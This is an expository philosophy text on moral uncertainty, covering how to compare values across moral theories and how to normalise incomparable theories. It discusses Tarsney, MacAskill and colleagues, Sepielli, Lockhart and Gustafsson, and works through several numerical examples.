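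This result is worrying, but it isn't a good reason to reject the comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any assessment of whether to go ahead. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, nobody would infer from this that destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. If Hedden's example shows that something is wrong, the fault may lie in maximising expected value when the stakes are enormous under one hypothesis.

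A complete sceptic also has to explain away a lot of ordinary talk. We understand what it means to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, or that we have a much stronger duty to give to the poor if Singer is right than if he is wrong. The sceptic could reply that these remarks are only about rank, so that Laura has just moved stealing further down her list of acts. But rank can't explain why it seems reckless to order factory-farmed chicken when one is only slightly more confident that it is permissible than that it is wrong. That judgement depends on how much worse the act would be if animals had rights. So at least some comparisons seem to make sense, even if we don't yet know what makes them true.

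### What two theories have in common

One possibility is that theories can be compared through something they agree about. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that she should bring about as much value as possible and that pleasure is valuable. She is unsure whether beauty is valuable as well. Let a *hedon* be some unit of pleasure, and let an *aestheton* be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara has credence p in the theory that values only pleasure, the expected value of an option is

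EV = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

With p = 0.6, for example, a funfair that produces 10 hedons and no aesthetons scores 10. A garden that produces 5 hedons and 15 aesthetons scores 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11, so she should choose the garden.

We can't change this verdict by multiplying the second theory's numbers by 10, because a hedon would then be worth ten times as much on that theory as on the first. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, and that value doesn't depend on whether beauty also matters. On this account, the comparison is true because both theories give pleasure the same value, and Clara can discover this by examining her reasons for thinking that pleasure matters.

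But those reasons could differ between the theories. Clara might think that only pleasure matters if there are objective moral facts, but that if there are none, morality means pursuing whatever we happen to value, including both pleasure and beauty. Pleasure is valuable on both theories, but for such different reasons that, as Tarsney says, we can't assume it is equally valuable on each.

A general test for when two theories agree about the size of a difference in value would be useful. Ross suggested looking for a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories, and in 2009 Sepielli proposed a way to find one. His method compares the gap in value between a first and second option with the gap between the second and a third. If the ratio of the two gaps is the same on both theories, the method treats each gap as the same size on both.

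MacAskill and colleagues show that this test leads to a contradiction. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each nine more years. On utilitarianism, we can measure the value of a life by its length in years. On a prioritarian theory, each extra year matters less the longer a person has already lived, so we can use the square root of the years instead. On both theories, saving both girls is exactly twice as great an improvement as saving one, so the gaps pass Sepielli's test. Saving one girl is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units.

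Now suppose that Annie and Betty are both 64. The theories still agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is still worth 9 under utilitarianism, but under prioritarianism it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore now worth about 16.5 utilitarian units. The book gives 18 because it rounds 0.54 to 0.5.

Even this difference can change what an agent should do. Suppose she divides her credence equally between the two theories and can give either nine more years to a 16-year-old or twelve more to a 64-year-old. Helping the older person is worth 12 on utilitarianism and about 0.72 on prioritarianism.

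| Exchange rate | EC of helping the 16-year-old | EC of helping the 64-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prioritarian unit = 9 utilitarian units | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 prioritarian unit = 16.5 utilitarian units | 12.8 | 11.9 |

The two exchange rates correspond to two ways of understanding prioritarianism. If both theories give the same value to nine more years for a 16-year-old, the prioritarian gives less value than the utilitarian does to nine more years for a 64-year-old. If they agree about the 64-year-old, the prioritarian gives more value than the utilitarian does to the 16-year-old's years. The formula doesn't determine which is right. Sepielli later gave up the test because of this objection.

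He also suggested defining a unit by a standard example, much as a metal cylinder in France once defined the kilogram. The unit might be the difference in value between listening to music and killing for fun. But an egoist and a utilitarian disagree about how large that difference is. The same problem arises with harmless examples, since the total view values a pleasant cup of tea the same however many people exist, while the average view values it less as the population grows.

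### Comparing only related theories

Tarsney's own proposal is more modest. He claims only that some theories have enough in common to be comparable, and calls a group of such theories a *comparability class*. To tell whether two theories belong to the same class, we have to look at why they assign the values they do, not only at the pattern of those values.

Tarsney's example is a version of sufficientarianism on which benefits to people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as benefits to people above it. As with prioritarianism, an agent who is unsure whether to accept this theory or utilitarianism must ask whether it doubles the value of benefits below the threshold or halves the value of benefits above it. Tarsney thinks the answer depends on the rationale for the theory. If deprivation is bad in itself, over and above the suffering it causes, then benefits below the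 threshold count for more than they do on utilitarianism. If the rationale is instead that people who already have enough cannot reasonably demand that others care about their wellbeing as much as those others care about their own, then benefits above the threshold count for less.

Some sufficientarians may offer no rationale. Even then, benefits below the threshold plausibly count for at least as much on sufficientarianism as on utilitarianism, and benefits above it count for no more. Tarsney calls this *rough comparability*. If r is the value of a benefit below the threshold on sufficientarianism, divided by its value on utilitarianism, then r is between 1 and 2.

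Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between the theories and can give either 10 units of welfare to someone below the threshold or x units to someone above it. If r = 1, helping the worse-off person scores 10 and helping the better-off person scores 0.75x. If r = 2, the scores are 15 and x. So she should help the worse-off person if x is less than about 13.3, and the better-off person if x is more than 15. Between these figures, the comparison is too rough to determine what she should do. The donor is in a similar position if she knows only that k is between 1 and 2, because the verdict changes at 1.5.

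Theories can also be comparable indirectly. A theory that values only pleasure shares no content with one that values only knowledge, but an agent may be able to compare them through a third theory that values both. But different routes may give different answers. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent with equal credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good keeps its value from theory to theory, these comparisons imply that a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure, which is a contradiction.

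As they report it, Tarsney answers that an agent should assume that a good has the same value on every theory unless she has a belief that explains why it doesn't. They object that this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that she needs to have any such beliefs. Their objection is fair against a general defence of comparisons, but it has less force in Clara's case, where the sceptic would have to explain why a unit of pleasure should become incomparable with itself when we add beauty to the list of valuable things.

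Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be few and small, and he has no general way of comparing utilitarianism with an absolutist theory of duty. But he argues that this doesn't count against hedging where comparisons are possible. A woman may be unable to compare her duty to fight for her country with her duty to care for a sick relative, even if she is certain that she has both. That is no reason to think an investor can't compare the expected returns on two shares.

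Tarsney tentatively suggests that an agent could weigh the theories within each class and then choose between classes by some other rule, such as following the most probable class. Suppose that she has 0.35 credence in the theory that values only pleasure, 0.25 in the one that values pleasure and beauty, and 0.4 in a theory of absolute duties. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow the theory of duties, but under Tarsney's suggestion she should follow the two theories of value, whose combined credence is 0.6, and weigh them with Clara's formula. This makes the problem of counting theories less serious, because splitting a theory into closely related versions doesn't change the credence in its class.

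Common ground won't always give comparisons that people like. Suppose T2 differs from T1 only in also counting future people's welfare. The donor can then use the welfare of people alive today as her common measure. But MacAskill and colleagues estimate the expected number of future people as at least in the tens of trillions, compared with the 7 billion alive when they wrote. If her gift could affect even a small fraction of them, the stakes on T2 would probably be far larger than those on T1. The equal stakes in the donor case are an assumption that a real donor would have to argue for.

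### Working backwards from what to do

Sometimes we are more confident about what an agent should do than about any comparison between her theories. Ross therefore proposed inferring the comparisons from judgments about what she should do. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory on which X is better than Y and 90% credence in a theory on which Y is better than X, and choosing X is nevertheless appropriate. If MEC is correct, the difference between X and Y must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second.

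We could treat the judgement about X simply as evidence for the comparison. Stefan Riedener's constructivism, which Broome also accepts, is the stronger view that comparisons are true *because* of facts about what it is appropriate to do. On this view, those facts don't reflect any prior fact about the size of the stakes.

A constructivist could ask the donor how confident in T1 she would have to be for A and B to seem equally appropriate. Suppose she says 0.8. Then 0.8 times the stakes on T1 equals 0.2 times the stakes on T2, so the stakes on T2 are four times as large. At her actual credence of 0.6 in T1, A scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, so she should give to B. This one judgement therefore settles every other choice between these theories, and she can test it by making the same kind of judgement about a different choice.

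The view also has a respectable precedent in ordinary expected utility theory where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody has to assign utilities in advance. If judgements about which options are permissible satisfy certain axioms, there are numbers that represent them, and a utility is whatever fills the utility term in the expected utility formula. Constructivists can reasonably ask why comparisons between moral theories should need a deeper foundation.

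MacAskill and colleagues answer that constructivism gets the explanation backwards. They describe Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% in Singer's view that she should give much of it away. Giving seems appropriate because much more is at stake if Singer is right. We don't infer the stakes from a prior judgement that she should give.

The practical difficulty is more serious. Suppose that an agent divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and an absolutist theory of duty, and can kill one person to save several others. Tarsney imagines that she should kill if and only if she would save at least seven. To explain why the threshold is seven, rather than six or twelve, a constructivist can say only that killing is appropriate at seven and not at six. If the agent has no firm judgement about that, she has nothing from which to infer how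 value compares across the two theories, and these are the cases in which she most needs a rule.

To find an independent measure, Sepielli suggested using how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone for an act if a given theory were true. But some people are reluctant to blame, and someone might be too depressed by a theory's truth to have much energy for blaming anyone. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be better to ask how much blame is *fitting*. They credit Riedener with the objection that we would then need an interval scale for fitting blame. The obvious way to construct one is to ask about gambles between theories, which again relies on judgements about what is appropriate.

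### A scale that all theories share

MacAskill and colleagues look for the missing fact in the nature of choiceworthiness, which they compare to mass. According to *comparativists*, the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. According to *absolutists*, each object has its own intrinsic mass, and the relations follow from that. If everything in the universe had twice its actual mass, all the ratios between masses would be the same, so a comparativist has difficulty explaining how the universe would be different. An absolutist can say that each object would have a different intrinsic mass.

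On an absolutist account of choiceworthiness, each option has a definite amount of it, which depends on whether theory T1 or T2 is true. A comparison between the theories is true when the differences between these amounts have the ratio it states. We can compare the amounts because they are all on the same scale, just as we can compare an object's actual mass with the mass it might have had.

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument for such amounts is that two theories can agree on every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake. Consider a woman who thinks that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, because her relationships with them give it additional value. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have decided that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she might have decided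 that she has a morally important relationship with everybody, so strangers matter more than she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. The two views rank all options in the same way, but more is at stake on kinship utilitarianism, so they call it an *amplified* version of Benthamite utilitarianism.

This distinction seems real. It would be fitting for the woman to feel disappointed if she became a Benthamite, but not if she adopted the kinship view. The reasons for the two views also differ. She might become a Benthamite because she finds it mysterious that relationships should add value, and she might adopt the kinship view because it seems arbitrary which people she is related to.

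On this account, "utilitarianism" names a family of theories, one for each possible size of the stakes. An agent who wants to compare it with prioritarianism has to decide how much credence to give each member of each family. MacAskill and colleagues think she should do this as she forms other moral beliefs, by considering cases and arguments and changing her existing views no more than necessary. She can dismiss a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much as on utilitarianism. Choosing between an exchange rate of 9 and one of 16.5 is much harder.

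She also has to know which theory's stakes she is unsure about. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 75% chance that the stakes on T2 equal those on T1, and a 25% chance that they are ten times as large. If we hold T1 fixed, A scores 6 and B scores

0.4 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100) = 13.

If we hold T2 fixed instead, B scores 4. The 25% chance is now a chance that the stakes on T1 are only a tenth as large, so A scores

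0.6 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1) = 4.65.

The ratios and probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the donor should give to B in the first and to A in the second. An account that provides only ratios leaves the verdict open. A universal scale at least implies that there is a right way to do the calculation, because either T2's stakes may be larger than she thought or T1's may be smaller. But the donor may have no idea which theory to hold fixed, and the scale won't help her decide if she can't find out.

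The account also depends on the contentious view that moral properties exist and come in amounts. MacAskill and colleagues accept that it may not apply to theories held by someone who rejects such properties. Tarsney raises a further puzzle. Two people could have the same credences in what look like the same theories, except that everything matters twice as much on all of one person's theories. It is hard to see what would make this true of either person. The puzzle makes no practical difference, since doubling every number never changes which option scores highest.

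Carr proposed in 2020 that we could do without theories altogether. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes the proposal, an agent has credences directly about how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the correct theory may be. She multiplies each possible degree of choiceworthiness by her credence in it and adds up the results. If the donor has 0.6 credence that giving everything to A is really worth 10 and 0.4 that it is worth 0, the average is 6. She never has to compare theories, but to have these credences she must already have placed all the possibilities on one scale. If she couldn't say how the stakes on T1 compare with those on T2, she will find it equally hard to say whether giving to B might really be worth 10 or 100.

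### When theories have different structures

These accounts, if they work, compare theories with interval scales. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls this the easy problem. The hard problem is what to do about theories with less structure or a different structure.

Some theories may provide only a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of them. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't supply an answer, because it requires *continuity*. Continuity means that if helping a stranger is better than not helping, and not helping is better than murder, there must be some risk of committing murder, however small, at which trying to help is exactly as choiceworthy as not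 trying. Someone who regards murder as absolutely forbidden may deny that any such risk exists. Theories that stay close to common sense may violate other axioms.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether purely ordinal theories deserve any credence. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999 to it, or bomb a school. On a purely ordinal theory, the second option is worse than the first and the third is worse than both, but we can't say that the third is *much* worse, which seems absurd. A more plausible view is that many moral theories have some numerical structure but not a precise scale.

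The paper therefore represents such a theory by a set of scales, much as we would give the latitude of Chile as a range. Whatever holds on every scale is part of the theory, and everything else is indeterminate. Tarsney's rough comparisons fit into this framework. But the more a theory leaves indeterminate, the less it can contribute to a decision. For a purely ordinal theory, the set includes every scale that preserves the ranking, and the rules that can still use this set would generally exclude only dominated options.

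Absolute prohibitions raise a different problem, because no finite amount of good can make up for violating one. Yet agents can sometimes hedge between absolutist theories without assigning numbers to wrongs. In Tarsney's example, David is certain that an absolute prohibition applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that an act would violate it. David can kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people, but Thomas may be innocent himself. David also has some credence in both a theory that permits killing an innocent person who poses a threat and a theory that forbids it.

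Suppose David thinks Thomas is 70% likely to be innocent, and independently has 60% credence in the stricter theory, which forbids the killing. The probability that killing Thomas would violate an absolute prohibition is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is below the 50% threshold, so David may kill him. If he were 80% confident in the stricter theory, the probability would be 0.56 and he would have to refrain. Both theories already apply this threshold to factual doubts, and David extends it to his moral doubts. The method fails if he also gives serious credence to utilitarianism, because that theory has no such threshold.

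Finally, some theories imply that certain values are incomparable. Often this incomparability is mild. For example, it may be better to become an outstanding clarinettist than a mediocre philosopher, even if neither an excellent clarinettist nor an excellent philosopher has the better career. MacAskill and colleagues suggest considering every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons, and counting one option as more appropriate than another if it has the higher EC under all of them. When the incomparability is mild, this will still settle most choices.

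Radical incomparability is much more disruptive. Suppose an agent is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism, but has 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. On utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 1,000,000 and curing the headache is worth 1. But one way of filling in the other theory's missing comparisons makes curing the headache worth a trillion and saving the lives worth 1. Curing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, against about 1 million for saving the lives. Other ways of filling in the comparisons reverse this order, so neither option is more appropriate.

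MacAskill and colleagues reply that if values are incomparable *within* a theory, we shouldn't assume that we can compare them with values on utilitarianism. Each completed version of the theory should instead count as incomparable with utilitarianism, and a separate rule for incomparable theories can then keep the theory's influence in proportion. Tarsney objects that this goes too far. Suppose that on one theory pleasure and beauty are both valuable but can't be compared, while on another only pleasure matters. Someone unsure which theory to accept should surely regard pleasure as equally valuable on both. MacAskill and colleagues aren't wholly convinced, but suggest that the rule for incomparable theories could apply to pleasure and beauty separately, which would keep the value of pleasure the same on each theory.

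## Putting theories on one scale when no comparison exists

Suppose the donor concludes that no fact fixes k, the number by which to multiply T2's values. She then has no expected choiceworthiness to maximise. But she still has 0.6 credence in one theory and 0.4 in the other, and it would be odd to ignore either just because she has no exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend that she choose a scale by a rule that is neutral between the theories. Across many different situations, a theory's influence on her decisions should depend only on her credence in it. They call this giving equally probable theories "equal say". The resulting scale works like a voting system, which lets people reach a decision without first settling whose preferences are strongest, except that each theory's vote is weighted by her credence in it. The scale is not meant to measure what is really at stake.

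We can compare three such rules on one of their cases, in which an agent divides her credence equally between two theories.

| Option | T1 (credence 0.5) | T2 (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

Averaging these numbers gives 5 for A, 49.5 for B and 50 for C. But C wins only because T2's numbers happen to be on a larger scale. If we divide T2's numbers by 10, B wins with 9, while A and C each get 5.

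### The Borda rule

The *Borda rule*, which comes from voting theory, uses only the order of the options. An option's score on a theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it. We multiply each score by the agent's credence in that theory and add up the results. A, B and C score 2, 0 and −2 on T1, and −2, 0 and 2 on T2, so with equal credence in the two theories, all three tie at 0. The scores don't reflect that B is almost as good as the best option on both theories.

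Purely ordinal theories have no such distances to ignore, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for them. They describe Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. But she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and the Borda rule favours it, with a score of 0.68 against −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

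Many voting theorists prefer rules that elect any candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because an agent who gains credence in a theory can end up choosing an option that is worse on that theory. In their example, a commander with credence in five theories chooses among four plans by picking the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. With 1/16 credence in the fifth theory, she picks plan D. If she raises that credence to 1/4 and keeps the others in proportion, the rule picks plan B, which the fifth theory ranks below D. This can't happen under the Borda rule, because an option that is ahead of another stays ahead when the agent gains credence in a theory that ranks it higher.

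### Equal ranges

Lockhart's *principle of equity among moral theories* does use distances. It treats each theory's best option in a situation as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. With the worst set to 0 and the best to 1, A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 on T1, and 0, 0.9 and 1 on T2. B averages 0.9 and the others average 0.5, so B wins.

Lockhart compared his principle to fair competition in an election, which counts all votes equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli objected that it is arbitrary to equalise the gap between the best and worst options rather than, say, the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about using the same procedure to compare people's utilities. Sepielli also pointed out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory,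 we should represent its stakes as small.

MacAskill and colleagues accept this last point for comparable theories. They argue that incomparable theories have no true stakes to misrepresent, but that some scales still plainly favour one side. Suppose we fix the scale for total and average utilitarianism by treating a benefit to the only person in the world as equally important on both. The total view then determines almost every practical choice about population, as in Hedden's example. If we instead fix the scale in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost all of them.

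Lockhart's principle can be just as partisan. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which all wrong acts are about equally wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her four relatives by lying, which the absolutist theory forbids. If we equalise the theories' ranges over everything she could ever do, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on utilitarianism. If that difference is equivalent to 20 billion lives, then on this principle she should refuse to lie even if her credence in absolutism were one in a billion, because four lives are only 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range.

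### Equal variances

*Variance normalisation* uses the values of all the options, not only the highest and lowest. A theory's variance is the average squared difference between its options' values and their mean. This differs from the variance of a single option's value across theories, which can serve as a measure of risk. To normalise a theory, we subtract its mean from each value and divide by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The resulting values, called z-scores in statistics, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every theory.

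On T1 the mean is 19/3, or about 6.33. A is 3.67 above it, B is 2.67 above it and C is 6.33 below it. The variance is therefore

(3.67² + 2.67² + 6.33²)/3 ≈ 20.2,

and the standard deviation is about 4.50. Dividing by this gives 0.82 for A, 0.59 for B and −1.41 for C. On T2 the mean is 63.3 and the standard deviation is 45.0, so A, B and C become −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. The factor of 10 has disappeared. The table shows the credence-weighted averages under each rule. Only the order within a column matters.

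| Option | Borda rule | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Equalising ranges and equalising variances give the same result here because T2's values are a mirror image of T1's, apart from the scale. The two methods can disagree when the theories' values are distributed differently. Suppose four options are worth 10, 10, 0 and 0 on T1, and 1, 0, 10 and 0 on T2. The ranges are already equal, so Lockhart's principle favours the first option, which averages 5.5, over the third, which averages 5. But the standard deviation is 5 on T1 and only 4.2 on T2. Equalising them gives T2 more weight, and the third option now scores higher, at 0.36 to the first option's 0.29. Sophie's case seems to need this kind of correction, since the absolutist theory puts nearly all acts at one of two extremes and utilitarianism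 puts very few there.

### What an equal say could mean

Another rule might do as well on these examples and better on others. A general argument would be more convincing and would also answer Sepielli's charge of arbitrariness. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord claim in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that equalising variance is the most plausible way to give theories an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for this in their book, relying on proofs by Cotton-Barratt.

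One argument is geometrical. A theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy never affects a decision, so we can measure how much say a theory has by how far it is from being uniform in this way. Treat the values a theory gives to n options as the coordinates of a point. T1, for example, is the point (10, 9, 0), and the uniform theories are the points whose coordinates are all equal. The squared distance from a theory with values v₁, …, vₙ to the uniform point (c, …, c) is

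(v₁ − c)² + … + (vₙ − c)².

This is smallest when c is the mean of the values, where it equals n times the variance. Since n is the same for every theory, two theories are equally far from uniformity exactly when they have the same variance.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the probability that a person's vote decides an election if all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. If an agent who has no idea how her credence will be divided among theories then gives slightly more to one of them, the expected choiceworthiness of her decision rises a little according to that theory. On this account, theories have equal power if the rise is the same for each. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that the rise must be measured on the same scale the agent uses to make the decision. They report that, under this condition, variance normalisation is the only method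 that gives every theory equal power.

The geometrical argument assumes that we should measure distance in a straight line. If we instead added up the absolute gaps between a theory's values and their mean, equal distance would no longer require equal variance. MacAskill and colleagues note that the usual treatment of ties under the Borda rule implicitly relies on such a measure. The argument from voting power also supports equal variance, which is some reassurance. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill on finding a principled method, reports that in a certain sense the work failed. Sepielli's charge is weaker against variance than against Lockhart's principle, but it still has some force.

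### Which options to count

All these scores depend on how we list the options. Suppose there are two morally equivalent ways of doing C. If we list them separately, the standard deviation rises from 4.50 to 4.76 on T1 and falls from 45.0 to 42.1 on T2. One unit on T1 then counts for 8.8 units on T2 instead of 10.

Such a change can reverse the verdict under the Borda rule. Suppose an agent can do nothing, flip a switch to divert a runaway train from five people to one, or push a large man in front of it. She has 0.4 credence in utilitarianism and 0.3 in each of two Kantian theories. Flipping the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4, so she should flip it. If she then learns that the switch can go either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing scores 0.6 and becomes the best option.

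MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem with a *measure*, which gives each option a size such that all the sizes add up to 1. If C has size 1/3, the sizes of its two versions add up to 1/3. We weight each option's squared distance from the mean by its size, so splitting an option leaves the variance unchanged. The Borda rule adds up the sizes of the options ranked above and below a given option instead of counting them.

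A measure also lets us handle infinitely many options. Suppose options are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and have sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. There is no best option, so Lockhart's principle doesn't apply, but the mean and variance are both 2. This works only if the sizes shrink fast enough. If the same options are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, each adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite and the theory has no variance to equalise.

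We also have to decide whether to normalise over the options the agent has now (the *narrow* approach) or over all possible options (the *broad* approach). MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow approach. An agent can at least roughly list what she could do now, but she has no idea where an act falls among all conceivable acts.

The narrow approach has a serious drawback when there are only two options. If they have the same size, they are equally far from the mean, so their z-scores are 1 and −1 on any theory that prefers one to the other, no matter how much is at stake. Lockhart's principle and the Borda rule also erase every difference in stakes between the theories. All three rules then choose the option that is more likely to be right, even if the difference in probability is slight. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that if the theories really are incomparable, it makes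 no sense to say that more is at stake on one of them.

Narrow rules also let an unchosen option affect the choice between the others. Jason is hiring, and has 30% credence in a theory that ranks the applicants A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. Under the Borda rule, he should hire C. If A withdraws, he should hire B, because two theories with a combined credence of 60% rank B above C. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that rules out needless losses will sometimes depend on irrelevant options in this way, unless a single theory always determines the choice. MacAskill and colleagues say that anyone who finds this objection compelling could reasonably adopt the broad approach.

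Many agents can compare some of their theories but not others. For these agents, MacAskill and colleagues give each group of comparable theories, measured on its common scale, the same variance as each incomparable theory. For an ordinal theory they use the Borda scores. They combine everything in one step, because working in stages can make an option win when it loses support. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A first, B second and C third. She has 2/9 in a theory that values them at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a comparable theory that values them at 0, 10 and 20. If she merges the two comparable theories first, the merged theory favours C and has a weight of 5/9, so C wins. If she then loses all credence in the theory that values A at 20, the ordinal theory has a credence of 4/7 and A wins.

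### Gustafsson's sequence of choices

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, presents a case in which My Favourite Theory leads an agent to do worse, in expectation, according to every theory she takes seriously. He abandoned the rule because of this case, which applies equally to the narrow versions of the Borda rule, Lockhart's principle and variance normalisation.

An agent divides her credence equally between T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, and thinks it equally likely to support either. Reading the paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.6. (Gustafsson's proof covers any increase of less than 0.25.) She will then have to choose between going up and going down, and the values of these options depend on what she has learned.

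| Situation and choice | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1: up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports T1: down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports T2: up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports T2: down | 4 | 4 |

If the paper supports T1, she now has 0.6 credence in T1, and going up is better on that theory. With only two options and two theories, that is enough for all of these rules to recommend going up. If the paper supports T2, they recommend going up for the same reason. So an agent who follows any of these rules will go up whatever she learns.

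Now consider this plan before she has read the paper. On the supposition that T1 is true, the probability that the paper supports T1 is

P(support for T1 | T1) = P(T1 | support for T1) × P(support for T1) / P(T1) = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6.

On T1, always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has an expected value of 4. By symmetry, the same holds on T2. She can therefore be certain in advance that, whichever theory is true, the plan she will follow has a lower expected value than another plan she could follow. We don't need to compare value across theories to see this, because each calculation assumes that one theory is true.

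The narrow rules go wrong by changing the exchange rate between the theories. When the paper supports T1, they treat a gap of 1 on T1 as equal to a gap of 3 on T2. When it supports T2, they treat a gap of 1 on T2 as equal to a gap of 3 on T1. Suppose the agent instead always counts one unit on T2 as k units on T1. When the paper supports T1, going up gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3k, so it is worthwhile only if k is less than 0.5. When the paper supports T2, going up gains 0.6k and loses 0.4 × 3, so it is worthwhile only if k is more than 2. No fixed k makes going up worthwhile in both situations.

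The choice she faces depends on which theory the paper supports, which may seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives a version in which an unrelated chance event selects the choice. Going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one choice, and these values are swapped in the other. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in either choice. Under the same rules, the agent goes up only when the theory she finds more probable favours it. That plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, less than the 6 she would get by always going down.

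The agent could avoid the trap by choosing a plan before she reads the paper and sticking to it. If she applies the Borda rule or Lockhart's principle to whole plans, she will always go down. Gustafsson replies that this makes her ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing justifies giving special weight to the moment when she made the plan. The objection about evidence is weak against the plan of always going down, because she can take both possible discoveries into account when she makes it. But her choice would still depend on options she can no longer reach, which seems strange.

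Evaluating the plans with her unconditional probability of 0.5 instead of 0.6, as an objector might propose, would make always going up look even worse, with a value of 3. Gustafsson also rejects this proposal because, with other numbers, it would rule out maximising expected choiceworthiness even for comparable theories.

The broad approach has a better reply, because it normalises over all possible options, so the exchange rate never changes. Gustafsson objects that there seem to be infinitely many possible options, so we would need a measure over them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest using the agent's fundamental prior credences as that measure, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on her past priors. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato's complaint that they add the measure ad hoc, without justifying it.

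These are serious objections to the measure, but they are separate from the sequential one. Gustafsson accepts that an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness will avoid dominated plans as long as she keeps her exchange rates constant, even if the rates are arbitrary, and he concludes that this might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty. He thinks even a universal scale would not remove the arbitrariness, because the standard arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one amplified version of it to another. The only other alternative he mentions is that rationality might require moral certainty, which he admits is little help to someone who is uncertain. His case therefore favours the broad form of variance normalisation over the narrow one, although the broad form is much harder to apply.

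### When theories agree with one another

Giving theories the same variance doesn't ensure that the final ranking follows each of them equally closely, because theories with similar values can reinforce one another. The normalised values on theory Tᵢ, written uᵢ, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The *correlation* rᵢⱼ between two theories is the average, over all the options, of the product of their normalised values. It ranges from −1, when those values are exact opposites, to 1, when they are identical. In the table with options A, B and C, the correlation is about −0.65.

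Variance normalisation ranks options by the combined score S = p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ. We can measure how closely this score follows theory Tᵢ by the covariance of uᵢ and S, which is the average of their product, since both have a mean of 0. A normalised theory's covariance with itself is its variance, 1, and its covariance with another normalised theory is their correlation. So

Cov(uᵢ, S) = pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ·rᵢⱼ,

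where the sum runs over all the theories other than Tᵢ.

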